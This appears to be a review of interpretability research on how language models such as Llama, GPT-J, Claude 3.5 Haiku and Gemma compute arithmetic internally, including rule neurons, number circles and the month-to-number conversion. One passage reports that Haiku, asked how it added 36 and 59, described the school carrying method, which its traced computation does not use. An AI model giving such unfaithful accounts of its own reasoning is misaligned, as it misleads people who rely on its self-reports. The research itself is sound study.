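Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations on numbers up to 300, mainly in Llama-3-8B. The model's early steps look much like those in GPT-J. For addition, six attention heads are enough to preserve 97% of the model's performance. One in layer 16 copies the first number to the last token, one in layer 15 copies the second, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. From layer 16 on, a linear probe can read the answer at the last token, and about 200 neurons in each MLP, or 1.5%, are enough for the calculation.

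They then recorded how strongly each of these 3,200 neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and compared the result with a long list of candidate rules. Most rules are of three kinds:

- A number or the result lies in a range. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.
- A number or the result has a certain remainder. One neuron in layer 17 responds when both numbers leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5.
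- The digits match a pattern, such as a result with a 6 in the tens place.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned a rule to a neuron if at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most fit the rule. For neurons that promote particular answers, they also considered which answers those were. They labelled 91% of the neurons for each operation this way, often with more than one rule.

Removing all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other problems. In a second experiment, removing neurons whose rules fit a particular problem hurt performance on that problem much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. The labels therefore at least partly indicate which problems a neuron helps with.

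Problems that Llama got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. Its mistakes therefore do not come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues treat such failures as a sign that the model lacks a robust algorithm. But a Clock with noisy circles would also sometimes give the right answer too little support, so the failures don't favour either account.

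They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. The final rules appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the rule neurons that lasted to the end of training accounted for about 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign that an earlier mechanism had done the arithmetic before the rules did.

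Two later papers extend this kind of analysis. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written as symbols, word problems and code in three Llama models. The neurons' labels largely agreed across the three forms, though less so for division. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), whose title refers to separate modules, not remainders, describes different groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In the units group at layer 15, pairs of problems that add the same last digits had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for random pairs. This difference is less than two standard deviations of the random pairs, so the groups are far from isolated from the rest of the sum.

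### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than neurons. They then graphed which features affect which others on a given prompt. The graph for 36+59 shows two parallel paths.

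In the imprecise path for size, features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". In the exact path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues call the features that combine two numbers *lookup table features* because they work like entries in the table of one-digit sums that children memorize.

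The two results together give 95. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of 92 is good enough if it is off by less than about 5. The method taught at school carries the 1 from 6+9=15 to the tens. The model needs no separate step for this, because its rough estimate is of the whole sum, not just 30+50. If the estimate is too far off, the answer will be wrong by 10, as in GPT-J.

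The model needs a step like the lookup if its features only add an input from each number and become active when the total passes a threshold. Such a feature's inputs for (6, 9) and (7, 8) have the same combined total as its inputs for (6, 8) and (7, 9). If it is active for the first two pairs, which both sum to 15, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, which sum to 14 and 16. The model therefore needs features for particular combinations of numbers before it can have a feature for the sum.

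When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph shows no such procedure. Haiku learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, separately from learning to add.

The model also uses the same lookup feature for sums that aren't written as arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the model's answer depends on the feature.

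Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4+5 promote the answer "9", but they also activate features that lead to "27". Other features that recognize the type of expression help determine which answer Haiku gives. This is a modest success on the composition test, because the output of one operation is in a form that another can use.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The replacement features are not the model's own neurons, so finding a table among them does not prove that Haiku stores one.

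### Do the accounts conflict?

For whole numbers, a lookup table and a rotation can be the same function. Suppose there is a feature for every pair of last digits, and each writes the point for its sum on the period-10 circle. Together, the hundred features turn the point for $a$ by the angle of $b$ in every case, exactly as a Clock does. Lindsey and colleagues trained their features to be mostly inactive, which tends to split a smooth map into pieces. Successor heads posed the same problem, since their digit features and the circles can describe the same vectors.

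The rules of Nikankin and colleagues overlap with the waves in much the same way. Take a neuron whose activation is a wave in $a+b$ with a period of 10, peaking at sums that end in 5. The tenth of problems that activate it most are those whose sums end in 5, so the test would label it with that rule. The test depends only on which problems activate the neuron most, not on how its activation varies across the rest. The neuron that responds when both numbers leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5 is similar, since a period-5 wave in $a$ combined with one in $b$ would peak there. The formula for adding angles needs neurons of this kind.

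*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both papers for the finding that language models represent numbers on several circles at once, which overstates how much the two papers agree. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to remainders. Circles would explain such neurons, but their experiments did not look for circles.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' focus on different layers. Nikankin and colleagues repeated their analysis on GPT-J, but examined single neurons only from about layer 17 on, where a probe can already decode the answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the sum is nearly finished by then, and from layer 19 the MLPs convert it into logits. A neuron that activates for results in a certain range could be responding to the helix of $a+b$. Both accounts would then be right about GPT-J, with the circles describing the late neurons'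 input and the rules describing their response to it.

The tests also used different ranges of numbers. GPT-J added correctly only 23% of the time on bare prompts with numbers up to 300, compared with 80.5% on numbers below 100 with an instruction in the prompt. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers separately, so a mechanism that works well for numbers below 100 may be more fragmented and less consistent for larger ones.

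Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons form a system. Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics unrelated and say that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. On their view, nothing ensures that the neurons for one remainder match the neurons for the next. The Clock requires such a match, because neurons with the same period must have peaks spread around the whole circle for their errors to cancel. Some neurons in Llama's last layers, such as one that mostly raises answers containing 63 or 64, also look too narrow for a sum of four waves. They might sharpen a code that earlier layers built from circles, or do part of the addition on their own.

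To settle this, someone would have to take the neurons that build the sum, sort them by period, and check whether each group covers its circle. Neither paper does this for GPT-J. But in Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in a single layer that fall into separate groups by period, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. That is more order than one would expect from a set of unrelated rules.

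## Calendar and clock questions: addition in base 10

Questions about months and weekdays are a natural place to look for rotation in a language model. A model that places the months on a circle could answer "What month is six months after August?" with a half turn, without a separate step for passing December.

### Circles for weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In both models, one group represented the weekdays in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. Mistral's month circle also had "winter" between December and January.

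They then gave several models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and took the highest-scoring day or month as the answer. Llama 3 8B was right on 143 of 144 month questions but only 29 of 49 weekday questions. Mistral was right on 125 month questions and 31 weekday questions. GPT-2 was right on 10 and 8, no better than guessing, even though it has both circles.

To test whether the larger models use the circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the day's token to a point on a circle. They moved this point from one day's position to another's and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

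These models therefore read the starting day or month from the circle. Engels and colleagues found another circle, for the resulting weekday, in Mistral at the last token, where the model outputs its answer. This circle became visible once they subtracted everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days. They suggested that late MLPs might compute the resulting weekday with something like the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

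### Trouble passing December

Feucht and colleagues tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with amounts of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with plain sums such as "6+8=". When the amount was at most one cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

Llama made most of its errors when the starting position plus the amount added came to more than one cycle. With months numbered from January and weekdays from Monday, "six months after August" gives 8 + 6 = 14, which is more than 12. The next table shows Llama's accuracy by the size of this sum, for amounts of up to two cycles.

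| Task | Up to one cycle | One to two cycles | Two to three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

On a circle, "four months after January" and "four months after November" are the same rotation, so a model that rotates the month circle should answer both equally well. But among questions that add one to twelve months, Llama correctly answered all 66 that stay within the year and only about two thirds of the 78 that pass December. The questions that pass December tend to add more months, which explains part of the gap but not all of it.

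### Where the month meets the amount

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where Llama combines the starting month with the amount. They trained it separately for each task, on pairs of prompts that Llama answers correctly. Attention heads bring both pieces of information to the residual stream at the last token before the MLP in layer 18. Swapping either the month or the amount in a small subspace just before this MLP usually gave the predicted answer. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the answer worked well.

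| Task | Start, before the MLP | Amount, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

The subspaces have 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other tasks. The two numbers in a plain sum are harder to separate, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama has already partly combined them by this point. Otherwise the four tasks look very similar, even though the search treated each one separately.

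If Llama got the answer by turning the month circle, that circle should be present at the last token around layer 18. Feucht and colleagues looked for it with the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. At the month's own token, they found the circle of the starting month throughout the network. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This suggests that Llama doesn't turn the circle, but the probe searches only the five strongest principal components, so it could miss a smaller circle.

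### Moving sums between tasks

The better evidence comes from copying activations between different kinds of question. If Llama answers the August question by computing 8+6=14 and then converting 14 to February, its state after layer 18 should be interchangeable with its state for the prompt "6+8=".

Feucht and colleagues first copied part of Llama's vector for a sum into its vector for a calendar question. They replaced only the part that lies in the combined answer subspaces of the two tasks. Copying from "6+8=" into any month question should produce February, because 14 is two more than 12. At layer 18, Llama gave the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time, and for months it was about as accurate as it normally is on sums of that size.

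They then copied states from calendar questions into sums. After they copied from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, Llama tended to answer 14 (8 + 6). It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and the copy never made a month more likely. Questions whose answer was March produced different numbers. Llama answered 3 when the starting month's number and the amount added up to 3, and 15 when they added up to 15. A state that held only a position on the month circle would be the same in both cases.

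If the sum sits on the circles described earlier, that would explain the answers that were 100 too high. The numbers 14 and 114 occupy the same place on any circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, because each of these divides 100. The hundreds digit has to come from something else, and calendar questions rarely involve numbers that large.

Llama gets some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues used the same method to copy from questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, the correct sum came out in 63% of cases. Much of the difficulty with passing December therefore arises after the addition, when Llama has to turn a number like 30 into a month.

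The training for the subspaces did not include these swaps between tasks, so the search could not have fitted the swaps by accident. The weekday results are messier. The copied sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the experiment described next, the results looked best with Saturday as 0. These may be the same numbering, because if Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and that experiment used only circles on which 10 and 0 are the same point. Still, Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

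### Turning the number circles by hand

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to find how Llama represents the sum. For each period $T$ from 1 to 150, a pair of probes predicted the cosine and sine of $2\pi(a+b)/T$ from the vector at the last token. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and for a broad range of long periods, from which they chose 50 and 100. When applied to the calendar questions without further training, the same probes showed the base-10 circles found for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than circles with periods of 7, 12 or 24.

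They then used the probes to change the sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. Setting the angle on each circle to the one for 6 should make Llama answer June instead of July. Averaged over all the prompts, the answers followed the chosen sum in all four tasks.

But this worked only when they also made the circles ten times larger than normal. Even then, results varied between prompts. Llama followed most of the chosen sums on "seven months after January", but hardly any on "three months after January". An intervention this strong can push the network into states it never reaches by itself, so it is weaker evidence than copying between tasks, which uses the model's own activations. Goodfire presents the steering as proof that the model computes with the circles, but the experiment better supports the description in a footnote, which mentions the enlargement and calls the account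 "compelling, but incomplete".

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that write the sum. For each neuron in the layer 18 MLP, they measured how much of its output direction lies in the subspace that holds the answer to plain sums. A score of 1 means the direction lies entirely in that subspace, and a random direction would score about 0.06. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above it.

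Repeating the search for the calendar tasks gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one were among the 28, so Llama uses a single adder for several kinds of question. Goodfire attributes this to the limited number of parameters, which leads training to favour reusing them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is plausible, since text presumably contains far more ordinary sums than calendar arithmetic.

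The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Neurons with different periods write in perpendicular directions, so they do not interfere with one another. Only two neurons have a period of 100, and they matter for plain addition but not for the calendar tasks, where the sums are small.

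Each neuron multiplies its gate reading by its up reading. Feucht and colleagues call 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task *split* because one direction reads mainly the starting hour and the other reads mainly the amount. For example, the gate direction of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up direction responds when the amount leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The other 11 neurons are *mixed*, meaning at least one direction reads both quantities to a similar degree. In plain addition, all 28 are mixed.

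### Working out 18+4

For "four hours after 18:00", the answer is 22:00. On each circle, the angles of 18 and 4 should add up to the angle of 22, once full turns are removed:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° |

The neurons have to produce the last column by multiplying and adding. Take the circle of period 5 and imagine four perfect split neurons. Let $\alpha=216°$ be the angle of 18 and $\beta=288°$ the angle of 4. Each neuron multiplies one coordinate of 18 by one coordinate of 4 and writes the result in a fixed direction on the circle:

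| Reading of 18 | Reading of 4 | Product | Direction written |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos\alpha=-0.81$ | $\cos\beta=0.31$ | −0.25 | 0° |
| $\sin\alpha=-0.59$ | $\sin\beta=-0.95$ | 0.56 | 180° |
| $\cos\alpha=-0.81$ | $\sin\beta=-0.95$ | 0.77 | 90° |
| $\sin\alpha=-0.59$ | $\cos\beta=0.31$ | −0.18 | 90° |

The horizontal part of the total is $-0.25-0.56=-0.81$, and the vertical part is $0.77-0.18=0.59$. The point $(-0.81, 0.59)$ lies at 144 degrees, which is the angle for 22, though none of the four neurons points in that direction by itself.

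Llama's real neurons are less regular, partly because the SiLU function removes most of the negative half of the gate's reading, but their outputs combine in the same way. Six neurons have a period of 5, and Feucht and colleagues plotted each one's output direction, scaled by its activation, for a range of starting hours. The sum of these vectors pointed roughly toward the correct remainder for each hour. They found the same result for 18+4 on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.

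The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this prompt. The numbers 2 and 22 fall at the same point on each of the four remaining circles, so the model can't use those circles alone to distinguish 02:00 from 22:00. Some other part of the network must supply the rough size of the sum. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded neurons with long periods.

### Removing the neurons

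To measure how much Llama depends on this group of 28 neurons, Feucht and colleagues ablated them by setting their activations to zero. In two separate tests, they set all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero, then reversed the sign of the 28 activations. The table gives Llama's accuracy, with amounts of up to one cycle for the calendar tasks.

| Task | Normal | 28 removed | Only the 28 kept | 28 reversed |
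|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% |

Keeping only 28 neurons in a layer of more than 14,000 adds surprisingly few errors. For plain addition, most of the new errors occur when both numbers are large, which again suggests that the 28 leave out some neurons with long periods. Reversing the signs of the neurons' outputs harms performance more than removing the neurons, as one would expect if the outputs are vectors on circles. A reversed vector points to the opposite side of the circle, so it supports a wrong answer rather than no answer.

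Llama still got 37% of the month questions right without the 28 neurons, compared with 8% for guessing, so some other mechanism evidently contributes. The neurons' importance also depends on the wording. On a question about the time of a flight, Llama's accuracy fell from 39% to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons, so the rest of the layer mattered just as much on that prompt.

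A smaller ablation tests what a single circle does by removing two neurons with a period of 2. One is active when an even and an odd number add up to an odd number, and the other when two even numbers add up to an even one. They push the output in opposite directions. Without them, Llama was less certain, and probability moved from the right month to the months next to it, which have the wrong parity. This is good evidence that the small circles sharpen the answer, as Goodfire proposed for the code as a whole.

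### Does this count as rotation?

Llama does not rotate the month circle to answer these questions. It might still rotate the number circles. With split neurons, and with the amount $b$ held fixed, the layer's contribution to the sum is

$$\sum_j u_j(b)\,\mathrm{SiLU}\big(g_j(a)\big)\,d_j,$$

where $g_j(a)$ is neuron $j$'s gate reading of the start, $u_j(b)$ is its up reading of the amount, and $d_j$ is its output direction. (In some neurons the two readings swap roles.) "Plus 4" is then a list of multipliers, one for each neuron, and "plus 5" is a different list for the same neurons.

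Without the SiLU, this expression would be a matrix acting on the vector of $a$. For the four perfect neurons above, that matrix is exactly the rotation through the angle of $b$. In the real model, the SiLU makes "plus 4" nonlinear, but the map only has to behave like a rotation at the points that represent whole numbers.

This can still be called a rotation even though it uses products, because adding two variable angles always takes some nonlinear step. The layer has only six neurons for period 5, too few to give each of the 25 entries in a table of remainders modulo 5 its own neuron. This counts against a lookup table, which is a more serious alternative, especially as neuron 8887 resembles an entry in one. The six neurons' outputs have to combine so that their errors cancel, as they do with sampled waves.

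A true rotation also preserves length, and the evidence that this layer does so is incomplete. The neurons of period 50 and 100 are almost inactive, so the output on some circles can be very short. Feucht and colleagues do not report whether the length on the other circles depends on the difference between the two numbers, as it would in a Pizza. This would be easy to check, because they measured the radius of every circle when they steered the model. For now, "addition of angles" safely describes what the layer achieves, while "approximate rotation" is a reasonable but less certain description of how "plus 4" acts.

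### Circles on both sides of the sum

These results are consistent with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the answer by moving a point on the weekday or month circle. They moved it at the token for the starting day or month, in layers before the addition. Replacing August with October there changes the input to the later computation, so the answer will change whether the model then rotates a circle, adds 10 and 6, or looks up the result. Their intervention stopped working around layers 15 to 17, when the model copies the day to the last token, just before the addition in layer 18.

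Their experiment adds to the account of Feucht and colleagues. By setting the rest of the vector to its average, it also removed most of any separate code for the number 8 from August's vector, but the answers still changed almost as much as with a full copy. If Llama 3 8B adds in the same way as Llama-3.1-8B, its later layers must be able to work out a month's number from the circle. Nobody has yet shown which heads or MLPs do this.

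The circle that Engels and colleagues found for the answer is also compatible with base-10 addition. In Mistral, it was clear at layer 25, late enough that it could result from converting a sum back to a weekday. For months in Llama 3 8B, they saw signs of a circle from about layer 18, but some of that could be the period-10 circle of the sum. The two periods are so close that, over their 144 questions, a circle of period 12 accounts for about 77% of the variation in a circle of period 10. From layer 19 on, they also needed to include the sum before wrapping, which distinguishes 14 from 2, to describe the vectors well.

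To convert a day to a number, a model would need only seven recognizable points, not a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle is more like seven separate states. In layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the vector for a weekday around the circle at a constant speed. Later layers changed little near each day and much more in between, so the model's output changed in steps.

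Gupta and colleagues also checked an observation by Engels and colleagues that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which had suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Clock times shifted the days along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a discrete state, but their train test is direct evidence that the model does not use the circle to determine the time of day.

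After the sum, Llama uses a circle again. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a closed curve to Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for the possible answers at layer 28, ten layers after the addition. When they moved the vector along this curve from Tuesday to Friday, the most likely answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The circle therefore affects the answer, but the model has already done the arithmetic by then. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth changes to layer 28 being so close to the output.

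Circles of days or months thus appear before and after the addition, and changing either one changes the answer. The copying experiments of Feucht and colleagues show an ordinary number in between. An experimenter who tested only the two circles could easily miss that number and conclude that the model turns one circle directly into the other.

### From 14 to February

The conversion from 14 to February is the least understood step, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama does it. The later layers need the rough size of the sum as well as its last digit, because 4 and 14 share the same positions on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, but 4 means April and 14 means February. They also need information about whether the question concerns months, weekdays or hours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* points out that a circle of period 12 would have made this conversion unnecessary.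 Llama uses fewer neurons for addition without one, but the conversion it then needs often fails.

The adder experiments all use Llama-3.1-8B, so they do not show that other models work the same way. A later section covers related tests in Gemma. The experiments also test only questions that count forwards. "Four months before July" requires subtracting the angle of 4, which the same neurons could do if an earlier layer flipped the sign of the amount's sine coordinate and left the cosine unchanged. Copying from "four months before July" into a plain sum would show whether Llama's intermediate result is 3, or 15 because it adds eight months instead.

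## How much of a model's arithmetic the circles explain

The adder in Llama-3.1-8B is one layer of one model, and even in that model some other mechanism produces some of the answers. Other models may depend on circles less, or contain circles that no later layer uses. Several studies from 2026 have tried to measure how much of a model's arithmetic depends on circles.

### Four claims about 23 × 17

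Kumar and colleagues listed 108 quantities for two-digit addition and multiplication, including digits, carries and column sums. They looked for each one in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. They used only problems that the model got right, and took all vectors from the final "=", just before the answer. They tested the four claims for the last digit of the answer as follows.

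1. Decodability: sort the problems by last digit and average the vectors in each group, so that 23 × 17 goes into the group for 1. Keep the directions along which the ten averages differ more than they do after shuffling the labels.
2. Shape: within those directions, fit six named shapes and a smooth curve that never repeats. A Bayesian score picks the winner by rewarding a close fit and penalizing unused flexibility.
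3. Ownership: delete the directions of related quantities, such as the 21 from 3 × 7, and fit again. The last digit *owns* its shape if the shape's lead over the smooth curve grows. Otherwise it *inherits* the shape.
4. Use: replace the part of the vector that lies in the shape's directions with its average, and measure the effect on the answer.

Before the vectors were adjusted, 89% of the combinations of model, layer and quantity passed the first test. But on average, at least 78% of the pairs of quantities had directions that overlapped more than random subspaces would.

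### Ribbons and tori

In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value. A torus combines two circles of different periods.

This is weaker evidence against the generalized helix than it sounds, because the six candidates did not include Kantamneni and Tegmark's full four-period helix. The helix that was tested had only one period. A torus with periods 10 and 5 is two of the circles from their helix without the line, and a ribbon includes the one-period helix as a special case.

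The ribbon does change what "+3" has to be. If the radius grows with $n$, the operator must lengthen the vector as well as turn it, by a proportion that depends on $n$. No rotation does that, even with a constant stretch. However, Kumar and colleagues describe the ribbon with five coordinates: $n$, $\cos\omega n$, $\sin\omega n$, $n\cos\omega n$ and $n\sin\omega n$. By the usual formula for the cosine of a sum,

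$$(n+3)\cos\omega(n+3)=\cos3\omega\,(n\cos\omega n+3\cos\omega n)-\sin3\omega\,(n\sin\omega n+3\sin\omega n).$$

The right-hand side is a fixed weighted sum of the old coordinates, and the same is true for the sine. So if a model keeps the five coordinates separate, "+3" is the same affine map for every number, and composing it with the map for "+4" gives the map for "+7". A ribbon is therefore compatible with structured operators, though not with pure rotations. The experiments delete or swap the shape's directions but never move a vector along the shape, so they don't show whether any model applies such a map.

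### Why most shapes are inherited

The ownership test was conclusive in 1,330 cases. Each case is one quantity at one layer of one model, with the vectors prepared in one of three ways. The quantity owned its shape in 19% of these cases and inherited it in the other 81%.

Arithmetic alone guarantees some of these results, including the one for the last digit of a product. The average vector for "last digit 1" is a weighted average of the vectors for the units products 1, 21 and 81, so deleting the directions of those vectors leaves nothing to fit. The last digit's shape was inherited in all 30 cases. The same reasoning applies to the carry from the units column. Across both tasks, none of the 129 answer-digit shapes and none of the 88 carry shapes belonged to the digit or carry itself, but the design of the test accounts for many of these results.

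An inherited shape can result from successful addition. Suppose a model adds numbers perfectly on a line, with each $n$ at $nu$ for a fixed vector $u$. Deleting the directions of $a$ and $b$ then deletes $u$, and the sum disappears too, so the ownership test would classify the sum's line as inherited. The test measures whether a shape has directions of its own, not whether the model computes with it.

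The interventions confirm that the two questions are separate. In 41% of the owned cases and 42% of the inherited ones, deleting the shape's directions changed the right answer's score by at least half a logit more than deleting random directions did.

The 46 cases that passed all four tests cover 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. One is GPT-J's tens column sum (3+5=8 for 36+59) at layer 20. Deleting the directions of the two tens digits nearly doubled the ribbon's lead, and deleting the ribbon's own directions cut accuracy by 35.5 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues read the ribbon as a code for the column sum itself. But the only related quantities they listed for this case were the two tens digits. They left out the whole sum, which is ten times the column sum plus a number from 0 to 18. GPT-J already has a helix for the whole sum at this token by layer 20, so the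 ribbon could come from that helix. The whole sum also matters most for the question of how models add, but it received only ten verdicts, three of them "owned".

### What the 61% measures

Deleting all the directions that carry a quantity lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average over the 1,330 cases. Deleting only the directions of its shape lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This is a good result for the shapes, because they have at most five dimensions, while the full set of directions typically has nine. For addition, the models differed widely:

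| Model | All directions deleted | Shape deleted | Share kept by the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −21.5 | −15.0 | 70% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −15.5 | −6.7 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.3 | −2.0 | 32% |

The 61% compares two deletions for one quantity at one token, and the ribbon's directions include its line, so it is not the share of arithmetic that circles explain. It also averages over layers that behave very differently. For the six main quantities of addition in Llama, deleting all directions at layer 16, just before the adder, caused a drop of 28.3 points, and deleting the shape caused a drop of 12.8. At layer 28 the drops were 15.3 and 0.2 points. So late in the network, Llama's answer still depends on these directions but hardly at all on the fitted shape.

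### Circles in Gemma

A more direct way to measure the role of circles is to swap only the directions that line up with them. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Readout* (2026), using Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that takes text and images. They used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. Swapping all 22 between two prompts made Gemma write the other prompt's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the type of prompt.

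They then ranked the directions by how closely each lined up with the Fourier features that probes find. Swapping the top 11 recovered only 23% of the full effect, and swapping the other 11 recovered about 7%. The figures don't add up to 100% because a swap counts only if the whole answer is right, so swapping both halves together can succeed where swapping either one alone fails. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 11 of 16 directions recovered 84%.

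The contrast is large, but neither number measures the effect of the circles alone. Even the directions most aligned with the Fourier subspace lay mostly outside it. On average, only 13% of their squared length was in the subspace in Llama, and 2.6% in Gemma. The 84% therefore includes a lot that is not on the circles. A second experiment avoids this problem by directly setting the Fourier coordinates to those of a chosen number. That number became Llama's top prediction in 52% of trials, but Gemma's in only about 5%, which is close to chance. Juan and colleagues tried several layers and positions in Gemma without success.

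In Gemma, the vectors begin to form a circle at layer 35, arranged by the last digit of the answer, and the circle is clear by layer 38. Like some other shapes found in models, it is easy to find but contributes little by itself.

### A rotation between text and images

Gemma can compute 52 from the text "17 + 35" or from an image of "91 − 39". Juan and colleagues tested whether it represents the 52 the same way in both cases. They learned a separate set of 22 directions for each combination of format and operation, then used one set in place of another.

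This recovered 53.2% of the effect of the set learned for the target format when moving between text and images of the same operation. To improve on it, they looked at how the vector changes when the answer changes, say from 52 to 71. They then fitted one rotation and one scale factor to map these changes in text onto the same changes in images, or the reverse. The next table shows the average recovery on new problems.

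| Map between the two formats | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None, same directions | 53.2% |
| Rotation | 71.8% |
| Rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

Random rotations recovered almost nothing. The scale factor from text to images was about 0.65, so changing the answer moves the vector about two thirds as far when the problem is an image as when it is text.

This rotation takes the change from 52 to 71 in one coordinate system to the same change in another. It is the same rotation whatever the numbers are, and it does not perform addition. In the terms used here, it is an operator for the relation "the same number in another format", and quite a good one, since it works on new problems and affects the output. Such maps also compose. Chaining a map between formats with a map between addition and subtraction recovered 79.9%, compared with 80.7% for a map fitted directly.

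Juan and colleagues also fitted an operator that does perform arithmetic, a single length-preserving linear map that takes the average vector of each number to that of the next. They fitted it using answers to text additions. On numbers left out of the fit, the result was closest to the correct successor in 65% to 70% of cases, for both formats and both operations. But the map became less accurate with each repeated application, and when they applied it inside the model, Gemma wrote the complete next number in only 9.5% of cases. They describe the map as a regularity in how the numbers are laid out, not as the mechanism by which Gemma adds.

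### Where Gemma keeps the next digit

Gemma writes 52 as two tokens, 5 and then 2. The unembedding needs nine directions to distinguish ten digits, so Juan and colleagues split their 22 directions into nine that affect the current digit through the unembedding and 13 that do not.

They then built a vector that took its nine readable directions from a prompt whose answer was 52 and its 13 hidden directions from a prompt whose answer was 57. Gemma wrote 57 in 69% of cases and 52 in 4%. In a separate run, they supplied the first digit, 5, and the hidden directions determined the next prediction in 77.6% of cases. The first digit was unaffected, because both numbers start with 5 and the hidden directions have little influence on the current token. Attention brings the hidden information forward when Gemma processes the next token, and two layers after the edit that information already points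 towards the new digit.

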